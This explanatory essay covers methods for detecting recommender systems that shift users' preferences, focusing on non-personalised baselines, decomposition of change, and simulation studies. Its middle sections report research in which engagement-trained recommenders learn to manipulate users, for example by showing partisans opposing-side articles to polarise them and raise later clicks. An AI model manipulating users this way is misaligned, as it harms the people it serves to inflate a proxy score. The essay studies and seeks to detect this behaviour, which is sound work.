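# Using non-personalised baselines to detect AI systems shifting user preferences

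## What a non-personalised baseline compares

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts on a social network, films on a streaming service or products in an online shop. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 survey by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, contrasts these systems with search engines. A recommender can offer items without a query, and its output usually depends much more on who the user is. This dependence is called personalisation, and it may be based on a history of clicks, a list of followed accounts, or details the user typed in when signing up.

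Most large recommenders follow similar steps. Moderators and automatic filters remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast program then cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, typically by predicting how likely this user is to click, watch, share or reply, and the highest scorers go into the feed. Many systems finish by reordering the list to spread out similar items.

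The behaviours that the scoring model predicts are called engagement. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that users produce during normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. It is a proxy for that value and can rise for different reasons.

Suppose a woman watches one cooking programme a week in January and one a day in July. She may always have liked cooking programmes, and the recommender found her more of them. Months of cooking videos may have given her a new taste. Or she may have moved into a flat with a decent kitchen and would have started watching cooking programmes anyway. The viewing log and the engagement score look the same in each case. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that standard engagement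 metrics assign no value to a change in preferences, good or bad, so a system that completely changed someone's tastes would still score well as long as that person kept clicking.

One proposed way to tell whether an AI system satisfies users' preferences or changes them is to compare its users with people who use a non-personalised baseline, a second version of the system that ignores the individual user. If the two groups were alike at the start and have different preferences at the end, personalisation caused the difference. The logic is the same as in a drug trial, and it raises two difficulties, which are deciding what to measure and what to give the control group.

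### What counts as a preference

"Preference" can mean what a person chooses, what they say they want, or what they endorse on reflection, and these often differ.

Platforms mostly infer what users want from what they choose, an approach economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. In the paper's model of media use, an impulsive part of the person moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A slower, forward-looking part can decide whether to leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive part. Sessions can therefore grow longer while the slower part gets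 very little out of them. If a feed shows more of the content that appeals to the impulsive part, people will consume more of it even if their liking for it hasn't changed.

Surveys measure what people say they want. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks people to rate earlier recommendations. Few users answer, the wording of a question can affect the result, and respondents tend to give answers that make them look good.

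Reflective endorsement is the hardest to measure. It involves what philosophers and some computer scientists call meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who plays jazz every evening in the hope of coming to like it wants their taste to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to baseline methods on the grounds that some users welcome the shifts that content causes, and only their meta-preferences distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. The objection seems right, and it applies to every baseline discussed below. A baseline can help to show that a taste changed, and how much more it changed than it otherwise would have, but not whether the person has cause to complain.

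A preference shift is a change in what a person would choose, or says they want, when the options are the same as before. This condition matters because a recommender changes the options all the time.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to Netflix data on two million users and about 7,000 titles. In the model, the chance that someone picks a title depends on their taste and, separately, on a boost the title gets from being recommended. Recommending a title to the average user triples the probability that they watch it. This can happen without any change in taste, because the person notices a title they would otherwise have scrolled past or never reached.

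The same study divides the gap between targeted users who get a recommendation and average users who do not into three components, none of which is a preference shift. The targeted users were already more inclined to watch the title, which accounts for 51.3% of the gap. Another 41.9% arises because a recommendation has more effect on well-chosen users. The remaining 6.8% is the effect of exposure itself, which is small because tripling a very small probability does not add much.

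People can watch different things because they were shown different things, but different feeds do not guarantee different viewing. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) starts from an apparent contradiction in the research on extreme content. Automated audits that blindly follow recommendations end up at increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false material, yet the browsing records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. Different feeds therefore lead to different preferences only if people consume what the feed offers and that consumption changes them.

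### Splitting a change into three parts

Between the start and the end of a study, a person's preference can move for reasons that have nothing to do with personalisation. It helps to write the whole change as a sum:

final − starting preference = (no system − start) + (baseline − no system) + (personalised − baseline)

"Final" means the preference after using the personalised system. "No system" means the preference the same person would have had at the same date without any recommender, and "baseline" means the preference they would have had with the non-personalised one. The first bracket is background drift, the change that would have happened anyway. The second is the shared effect, the change that the personalised and non-personalised versions both cause. The third is the personalisation effect. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers and doesn't depend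 on any theory of how people change.

In an invented example, someone's taste for political video starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, shortly before an election. It would rise to 44 with no system, to 52 under the non-personalised baseline and to 60 under the personalised system. Of the total rise of 20 points, 4 come from the election, 8 from the service without personalisation and 8 from personalisation. A study that compares the personalised system with the baseline correctly finds that personalisation adds 8 points, but this is only half of the 16 points that the service adds in total.

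If the personalised figure were 52 and the others stayed the same, the sum would be 4 + 8 + 0, and the comparison with the baseline would show no difference. The system would still have moved this person by 8, because without it they would be at 44. The baseline would have moved them by the same 8, so the subtraction removes that effect, and a reader could easily conclude that the system doesn't change people's tastes. This could happen whenever the cause is something the two versions share, such as autoplay or a catalogue with a lot of political video.

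The comparison can also err the other way. Suppose the personalised figure is 44 while the baseline stays at 52. The difference is now −8, as if personalisation had dampened an interest in politics, although the person stands exactly where they would have stood with no recommender at all. All the movement beyond drift happened in the control condition. (The name "shared effect" fits badly here, since only the baseline has caused the 8 points.)

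Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the choice of comparison explicit. To say that a system influenced someone, they write, one must answer the question "relative to what?", and their answer is the absence of the system. They let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and ξ^θ for the whole path that θ takes over time. A policy π is the rule by which the system picks its actions, and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. The system influences the person if

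Pr(ξ^θ | π) ≠ Pr(ξ^θ | π_noop)

that is, if the probabilities of the various paths differ from what they would be under inaction. By this definition the person who ended at 52 under both versions was influenced, since 52 is not 44.

The definition is also usefully stricter than the sum above, because it uses the whole distribution rather than an average. If personalisation moved half of a group up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average personalisation effect would be zero although everybody had moved, and a study of polarisation that measured only averages would miss the change.

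Researchers cannot observe all the terms for one person, because each person experiences only one of the conditions. They instead assign people to conditions at random, so that the average of one group can stand in for what would have happened to another. A platform can do this fairly easily for the personalisation effect, since it controls both feeds. Separating background drift from the shared effect requires a group that stays off the service, which is much harder to arrange.

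### The candidate baselines

Subtracting a baseline removes the part of the measured change that the baseline would also have caused. Candidate baselines differ considerably in what they remove.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting preferences | Differences between people that existed at the outset | Background drift, shared effect and personalisation effect, all mixed together |
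| No system | Background drift | Shared effect and personalisation effect, measured against whatever people do instead |
| Random order | Background drift; the effect of using the service and seeing its catalogue | Every effect of selection, including selection by general appeal, which needs no user data |
| Chronological order | Background drift; the effect of the accounts the user follows | The effect of ranking, and of any items from accounts the user does not follow |
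| Most popular | Background drift; the pull of items that most people like | The effect of fitting items to the individual |
| Same system without user data | Background drift; the effect of the catalogue, the design and the general training | The effect of using this person's data |

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try using users' starting preferences as a baseline, which has the advantage of needing no second group. They call this proposal very crude because people's preferences routinely change without a recommender's influence. They also use a random recommender to approximate natural change.

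A comparison with "no system" reflects people's other surroundings as much as the service itself, because people who leave a service go somewhere else. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reports two experiments in which people were paid or asked to stay off social media. In the United States, several weeks away produced small declines in measures of polarisation on political issues. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, two weeks away increased a measure of hostility between ethnic groups, and the result depended on how ethnically mixed the participants' offline circles were.

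Chronological feeds are less neutral than their reputation suggests. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani note that these feeds give more space to accounts that post more often, have no defence against spam, and can contain a higher share of borderline material than ranked feeds. A list of every new item in order of arrival would be practically useless on YouTube or Spotify.

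A chronological feed is also partly personalised, because it consists of posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, use the term baseline feed for what a user would see without algorithmic filtering, and give Twitter's chronological timeline as an example. They accept that this feed will contain conspiracy theories if the user enjoys them. If a recommender has already changed what people like, and they have followed new accounts as a result, both groups start the trial with those follows, so comparing the groups cannot detect the earlier change.

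The version without user data, such as a chat assistant with its memory switched off, is the closest match to the personalised system, so it isolates personalisation better than any other candidate baseline. The close match also means that this comparison can miss the most. If training for engagement has taught a system to push everyone towards the same sensational material, both versions will do so, and comparing them won't reveal it.

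Estimates for Netflix show how much the choice of baseline matters. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that engagement would fall by 16% if the company replaced its recommender with random selection, by 12% if it recommended whatever is most popular, and by 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what (and so is itself personalised). The recommender under test is the same in all three comparisons, so the differences come from the baseline. A measured preference shift would depend on the baseline in the same way.

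### Offering both groups the same options

During a trial, the two groups see different items, so their clicks reflect both what they prefer and what they were shown. To isolate preferences, researchers can stop the treatment, offer everyone the same options, and compare what they choose or say. Any remaining difference larger than chance would produce must come from what the groups experienced earlier.

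Google's advertising team built a working version of this test, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), to find out whether the ads on its search page change people's general readiness to click on ads. The team first treated two groups identically to check that they were alike, then showed them different ads, usually for about three months. In a final "post-period", it treated both groups identically again. Engineers normally use such identical comparisons to find faults in their equipment, but here a difference between the groups measured how the earlier ads had changed people's readiness to click.

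The drawback is that this method gives no results until the treatment has ended. To get results sooner, the team drew a fresh group every day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the ordinary ads. On that day the fresh group and the long-treated users both got the new treatment, so any difference in their behaviour reflected their different histories. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' readiness to click moved gradually to a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

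These trials compared ad policies, but the same design can also be used to compare a personalised feed with a baseline. Two cautions apply. First, "the same options" has to mean the same items. If both groups go back to a personalised recommender, it will show them different items because their histories differ. Second, the test shows that people have changed, but not what changed in them. A user who stops clicking on ads may want the products less, or may have learned that the ads are poor.

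The simplest form of the test has everyone rate a fixed or random list of items. *SimUSER* (2025) uses it on users simulated by language models. The recommender showed 50 of them only action and horror films, and they rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of scrolling. Their ratings for those two genres rose, especially after more than 20 pages, while very different genres tended to get lower ratings. The measure is sound because the films to rate did not come from the skewed feed, though it measured language models imitating people.

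Tests on real people can miss an effect if they stop too early. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* notes that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender, longer than a trial of a few weeks would capture. But long trials lose users, which can make the comparison misleading. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value...*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) used real click records to simulate a streaming service that puts advertisements between streams. The tested change increased ad clicks at first, and in the long run the users who were still active clicked about as much as the control group. But the change reduced the total number of clicks the service could expect, because it drove more users away.

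If some users quit, a comparison of preferences can produce a false positive. A personalised feed might change nobody's taste but annoy people who dislike politics until they quit. The remaining users would then like political video more, on average, than the baseline group does, and researchers who give a same-options test only to them would wrongly find a shift in preferences. The test has to include everyone the researchers originally assigned to a group, including those who have stopped using the service.

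## Theory: why maximising engagement can reward changing people

Training adjusts a recommender in whatever direction raises its score. If the score is engagement, it can rise because the system finds what people already like, or because people come to like things that are easier to supply. Training can therefore reward changing people's tastes even if nobody intends it. This only requires that some tastes produce more clicks than others, that recommendations can move people towards those tastes, and that training credits the later clicks to the earlier recommendation.

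Some tastes produce more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, mention that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that a strong preference for one kind of content may bring more clicks than a weak one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, stress predictability. A system whose score depends on predicting clicks does better when its users become more predictable or when unpredictable users leave.

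### A two-period example

Suppose a system recommends two videos to one person and earns a point for each click. At the start the person clicks on a gardening video with probability 0.5 and on a political video with probability 0.4. Seeing one political video, clicked or not, raises the 0.4 to 0.8. Gardening videos change nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

| First video | Second video | Expected clicks on first | Expected clicks on second | Total |
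| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gardening | Politics | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Politics | Gardening | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Politics | Politics | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A short-sighted system shows whatever is most likely to get a click now, so it shows gardening twice. A system that plans ahead opens with politics, which gets 0.1 fewer expected clicks in the first period but 0.3 more in the second. If γ is the weight on a later click relative to an immediate one, this is the better plan when 0.3γ > 0.1, or when γ is above one third. The system doesn't need to represent "taste" to learn this, because in logs from many users, sessions that open with politics would have more clicks.

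A baseline feed that picks at random would itself raise the average chance of clicking on politics to 0.6. Compared with that baseline, the planning system would seem to raise the chance by 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the short-sighted system would seem to lower it by 0.2.

### Short-sighted learners that act as if they planned

One precaution against this is to train only on immediate clicks, but Krueger and colleagues found that it can fail even when the score stays the same. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Training only on immediate clicks is supposed to hide the incentive to change users.

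One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately but adds a full point in the next round, so a learner that values only the current reward should never do it. Ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often cooperated. One reason is that the copying step compares learners after they have received the points from earlier cooperation, so it can favour those that cooperated, even though no single learner looks ahead.

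Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed in a similar way with no weight on future rewards and no copying step. It settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs. This result is more fragile because it appeared only when the learner started from a specially chosen point.

The same paper simulates a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article makes users of that type slightly more interested in similar articles, and users come back more often if the top article suits them. Preference shift is therefore built in, and the experiment tests only whether the training method increases it. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner and shifted users' interests faster and further. When the methods were compared at equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above about 60% accuracy. That figure is specific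 to the toy model, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about reassuring test results from weak systems. The audience also typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, an extreme case of selective quitting.

### Tampering as a learned strategy

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that plan by design, because reinforcement learning trains them by trial and error to maximise total reward over a sequence of actions. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward through this path. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations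 had no effect on preferences.

That definition includes a personalised baseline, in which the same algorithm uses the same user histories but serves people whose tastes cannot change in response to recommendations. These people have to be simulated.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a Q-learning system that makes 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two sources. The crucial assumption is that seeing the opposing side's articles makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though they say their version is greatly simplified.

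With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did neither with the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise. As in the two-period example, the system gave up clicks early to gain more later, but here it did so over 30 steps and profiled users first.

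A much cruder policy earned about as much reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner kept arriving at tampering even though other policies earned nearly as much. The similar rewards also mean that the gain from tampering was small in this environment. The crude policy is a poor control because about a third of its random picks come from the opposing side, so it polarises partisan users too. Comparing final preferences under the two policies would therefore understate the learner's effect.

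### Narrowing without any planning

If the political video in the two-period example starts at 0.55 instead of 0.4, the short-sighted system shows it first because it is the best choice at that moment. The person's taste for politics still rises to 0.8.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses the long-run consequences of such effects. In its model, a user's interest in item a at time t is a number μ_t(a), which can be positive or negative. Each time the system shows the item, this interest changes by a partly random step that depends on its current level. Suppose the steps have a maximum size, and that interest tends to rise by at least some fixed amount once it is high enough and to fall by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough. Then, under mild further conditions, μ_t(a) goes to plus or minus infinity with probability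 1 if the system keeps showing the item for ever. This holds regardless of how the recommender chooses items, since its choices only determine which interests diverge and how fast.

The paper then simulated five recommenders, each serving 5 items at a time from a catalogue of 100. The one that moved interests fastest always served the items with the most power to raise interest, which also maximises clicks over the long run. Next came a short-sighted system with perfect knowledge of current interests, then two bandit algorithms, which learn what a user likes by trying things out, and finally random selection. Under every system except the random one, the user's top interests quickly narrowed to five items. Random selection still moved interests, so in this model a comparison with a random baseline would miss any shift that both systems cause.

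How far this applies to people depends almost entirely on the assumed dynamics. In the paper's simplest version, μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b. If k is positive, interest grows without limit. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the item appears. Which values describe real people, and for which kinds of content, is an empirical question. The result also depends on the catalogue being fixed. When Jiang and colleagues added new items at a steady rate, the runaway stopped under random selection and both bandits, but not under the two systems with perfect knowledge.

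More recent work drops the assumption that users are passive. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), if a user with opinion x₀ clicks on everything and their feed always takes position u₀, their opinion ends up at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where η is the weight of the original opinion. For example, if η is 0.6, a firm opponent of some policy (−1) who sees only articles in favour (+1) ends up at −0.2. A user who clicks less and less returns to x₀, but eventually abandons the platform. A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), calculates that this trade-off is worthwhile for people who care enough about keeping their original opinion. If real users behave like this, falling engagement may sometimes mean that people are resisting influence.

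Two simulation studies by the same group show how much the narrowing result depends on the comparison. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained recommenders on simulated purchases that started from Amazon data, and reported that the feedback loop made individual purchases more diverse. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added music listening and called such increases illusory. The increases appear when one compares the final states of simulations that differ in how often users follow recommendations. Within any one simulation, individual diversity fell over time under every recommender.

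"Illusory" seems too strong. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity and had little effect on its trend, so recommendations are a doubtful explanation for the decline. When the simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from their own past favourites, which could narrow consumption even without recommendations. Comparing the simulations with each other is the relevant way to find out what recommendations add. In either case, the measured outcome is consumption rather than preference.

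### Training as if the user could not be influenced

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove the incentive without specifying which preferences are good. They score each action by the reward it would earn if the user's preferences developed as they would have under some default behaviour.

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. In the two-period example, the same rule values the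 second political video at 0.4 whatever the system showed first. Showing politics twice is then worth 0.8, less than the 1.0 for showing gardening twice.

The rule needs an estimate of how preferences would have developed by default. A designer can assume that they stay at their starting values, assume that they follow some natural trend, or simulate the user's response to a default recommender. Farquhar and colleagues consider the last option the most principled and use a random recommender as the default, which makes a non-personalised baseline part of the training. When they tried all three in Krueger's toy news environment, each slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and the random default did slightly better than the others.

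None of them stopped the drift. Simulated users in that environment always grow fonder of what they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations moved them somewhat. The method is safe only if preferences are what the authors call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say this could fail if the articles that most interest someone, given their present views, also radicalise them. In practice, a designer also has to rely on simulation or further assumptions, because experiments alone cannot identify the quantity that the method optimises beyond a single step.

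Other proposals limit the influence itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sets a budget for how far preferences may move from where a reference policy would have taken them, both at each step and in total. When preferences can't be observed, it compares people's choices in a fixed decision context, much like the same-options test. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) rewards engagement but penalises large departures from an uncontrolled baseline. A budget measured against a reference policy doesn't count any change that the reference policy would also cause.

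### What a detector should look for

If these models are right, a detector should find preferences moving towards tastes that are strong, well supplied or easy to predict, and moving further under a system that optimises for the long run than under a short-sighted one. If the system deliberately gives up clicks now to change preferences and gain more later, the logs should also contain recommendations that get fewer clicks than the available alternatives, followed by a rise in clicks on something else. A comparison with a random feed cannot separate this strategy from the side effects of accurate recommendations. Comparing long-horizon and short-sighted versions of the same personalised system would come closer.

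It is unclear how many deployed systems optimise for the long run. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write that reinforcement-learning recommenders are still largely experimental and not yet widely used, but Kasirzadeh and Evans say that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to adopt them. Long-term rewards can also be introduced less conspicuously. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a framework, now running on several parts of Pinterest, that adds predictions of later engagement to the ranking process. One of its rewards is for users starting to use the site in ways that go beyond their established interests. This might help people find something they already wanted, or it might give them a new want. The Pinterest team measured improved retention in live experiments,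 but that result is compatible with both.

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The formal results cannot provide that measurement, because they are all derived from the assumption that recommendations change people.

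## Simulations that measure distance from a random recommender

The models in the previous section assume a rule for how recommendations change people. In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues try to learn that rule from data. Before releasing a new recommender, a platform could then estimate how the system would shift its users' preferences and compare this with how the same users would change under a random recommender. The paper tests the idea only on simulated people.

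### Inferring hidden preferences from choices

The method represents each person and each item as a vector, or list of numbers. An item's numbers might record how much gardening and how much politics it contains, and a person's numbers how much they like each. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the engagement value u·x, the value that a person with preferences u gets from item x. At each step, the recommender shows a set of items, called a slate, and the person picks one. Preferences can change at every step, so u_t denotes a person's preferences at step t.

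The platform sees slates and choices but never sees u_t. To infer it, the method needs a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues assume a version of the conditional logit, a standard model in economics:

P(x | slate, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^{β u·x}

The number β sets how closely choices follow preferences. Suppose half the slate is gardening videos, (1, 0), and half is political videos, (0, 1). A woman with preferences (0.6, 0.8) mildly prefers politics. With β = 4 she picks politics 69% of the time, and with β = 1 only 55% of the time.

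The first factor in the formula accounts for supply. If the slate contains more political videos, the model predicts more political choices even if preferences haven't changed. Because the model adjusts for supply by calculation, rather than by experiment as in the same-options test, the results depend on the formula being roughly right.

A neural network then takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit users' actual choices, so it requires no data on the preferences themselves and no specification of how they change.

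To test a new recommender, the researchers run it in a loop with the trained network. The recommender produces a slate, the network predicts how likely the user is to make each choice, and the computer randomly draws one choice according to those probabilities. The slate and the choice join the user's history, and the loop repeats. Each run simulates one possible future for one user, so the researchers average many runs to estimate how preferences would develop.

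This forward simulation starts from people whom the existing recommender may already have changed. The paper therefore also uses one network to estimate a person's initial preferences from their later choices, and another to simulate the same period from that starting point under a different recommender. In principle, this could reveal a shift that happened before any trial began, which a randomised comparison cannot do. In the paper's tests, these estimates were somewhat less accurate than those from the forward simulation.

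### Natural preference shifts and the distance formula

A forecast that preferences will change does not show that anything is wrong. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", ways of developing preferences that they are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as worth investigating. This avoids having to define bad changes. In the simplest safe shift, people keep their initial preferences. Another is natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes in someone who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Since no such person exists, the paper instead uses the preferences that a user would develop with a random recommender.

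The distance between the preferences that a recommender π induces and those on a safe path is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t·u_t^π − x_t·u_t^safe ]

Here x_t is the item the person picks at step t while using π, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The first term is that item's value to the person as they are now, and the second is its value to the person they would have been on the safe path.

In a two-step example, the first number is again gardening and the second is politics. Under the new recommender, a person's preferences are (0.6, 0.8) at the first step and (0, 1) at the second. Under a random recommender, they would have been (0.8, 0.6) at both steps. The person picks a purely political video each time. The first step contributes 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the second 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so D = 0.6.

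D measures how much better the chosen items suit the person the system has produced than the person the baseline would have produced, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the person had picked a gardening video at the first step, that step would have contributed 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A video with equal parts of both topics would have contributed zero. The two sets of preferences are equally far apart in these two cases and in the original example. A system could change someone a great deal and still score near zero, as long as it served items that both versions of the person would like. The paper says that other measures could replace D.

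The same formula can act as a penalty during training. Let r be engagement under current preferences, r₀ the value of the same items under initial preferences, and r_n their value under natural ones. Subtracting each distance with weight ν gives

r − ν(r − r₀) − ν(r − r_n) = (1 − 2ν)r + νr₀ + νr_n

The experiments use ν = 1/3, which gives the three terms equal weight. The penalised system therefore optimises its recommendations for three versions of the user at once.

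### A simulated world with two attractors

Checking the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so the researchers created simulated users. Preferences and items are points on a circle, and the engagement value is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposites. The items are spread evenly around the circle. In slides for a talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues show preferences ranging from sensationalised news to dry journalism.

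All the users start near 130 degrees. β, which measures how closely their choices follow their preferences, has a local peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. The choice formula implies that someone who sees an even spread of items gets an engagement value of about 0.45 per choice at 80 degrees and about 0.86 at 270 degrees, where they pick unsuitable items less often. A recommender that maximises engagement over time therefore gains by moving people to 270 degrees, although 80 degrees is much closer to where they started.

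The simulated users' preferences also adapt to the feed. Under a rule based on an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, users tend to adopt preferences that they expect their future feed to satisfy, and they expect that feed to be an exaggerated version of the current one. Users must pick something from every slate, so the simulation has no condition without a recommender, and the random recommender stands in for one.

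The researchers generated 10,000 interaction histories of 10 steps each and trained the network on 7,500 of them. They compared short-sighted recommenders with long-horizon ones, which use reinforcement learning. In the first test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated the scores using the true rules of preference change. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

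| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum of the three | Distance from natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 0.71 |

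The last column follows from the formula: it is engagement minus the value under natural preferences.

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one but did much worse on both safety terms. It moved users away from their starting point and bunched them in one region. On balance, the items they picked there would have had negative value for the people they would have become under a random recommender. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

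Under the random recommender, users drifted towards the other attractor, at 80 degrees, so part of the measured distance comes from two groups of users moving in opposite directions.

The penalty cut the long-horizon system's distance from 8.58 to 0.71. Engagement fell by 30%, to a level below that of the short-sighted system with no penalty. The paper describes this drop as slight, which seems an understatement, since few companies would accept it voluntarily.

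The penalised long-horizon system served users' initial preferences better than their current ones. The items users picked were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones, so the system's distance from initial preferences is −0.93. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimising this distance would produce a system that acts to keep people from changing.

### When the user model is learned

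A real platform would not know the true rules of preference change, so a second test replaced them with the trained network. On histories outside its training data, the network inferred the next step's preferences almost as accurately as an exact calculation from the true rules. It also forecast well how the preferences of 1,000 users would drift under the random recommender, although none of its training data came from exactly that system.

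The researchers then used the network to score the long-horizon recommenders and to train new ones that never interacted with the "real" simulated users.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum | True distance from natural | Estimated distance from natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on the users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
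| Trained on the network | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Trained on the network, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Penalised training worked almost as well on the network as on the users, with a true sum of 15.52 against 16.05. The estimates also ranked both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones. (The paper reports that the ordering of the systems is preserved, but the two penalised ones narrowly swap places.)

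The network did less well at measuring distance. It estimated a distance of 3.53 for a system whose true distance was 8.58. In both unpenalised cases, the error made the system look safer than it was. A platform could perhaps use such estimates to choose between two candidate systems that differ widely, but not to certify that one system's influence is small.

### Random content also changes people

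A random recommender has no aim, but it does have an influence. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, study a population in which everybody receives the same messages. People move towards a message they partly agree with and away from one they partly disagree with. If u is a person's opinion and v the message, the new opinion points in the direction of

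u + η(u·v)v

where η is the strength of the influence.

Suppose two people have opinions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), so they agree on the first topic and disagree on the second. Both receive the message (0, 1), which concerns only the second topic. With η = 1, the first person moves to about (0.35, 0.94) and the second to about (0.35, −0.94), so the same message pushes them further apart. Hązła and colleagues prove that if opinions start out evenly spread and every message is random, the population eventually splits into two equally large camps with opposite opinions. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021) extends this result to many variants of the model, though in some cases only a weaker form of polarisation appears.

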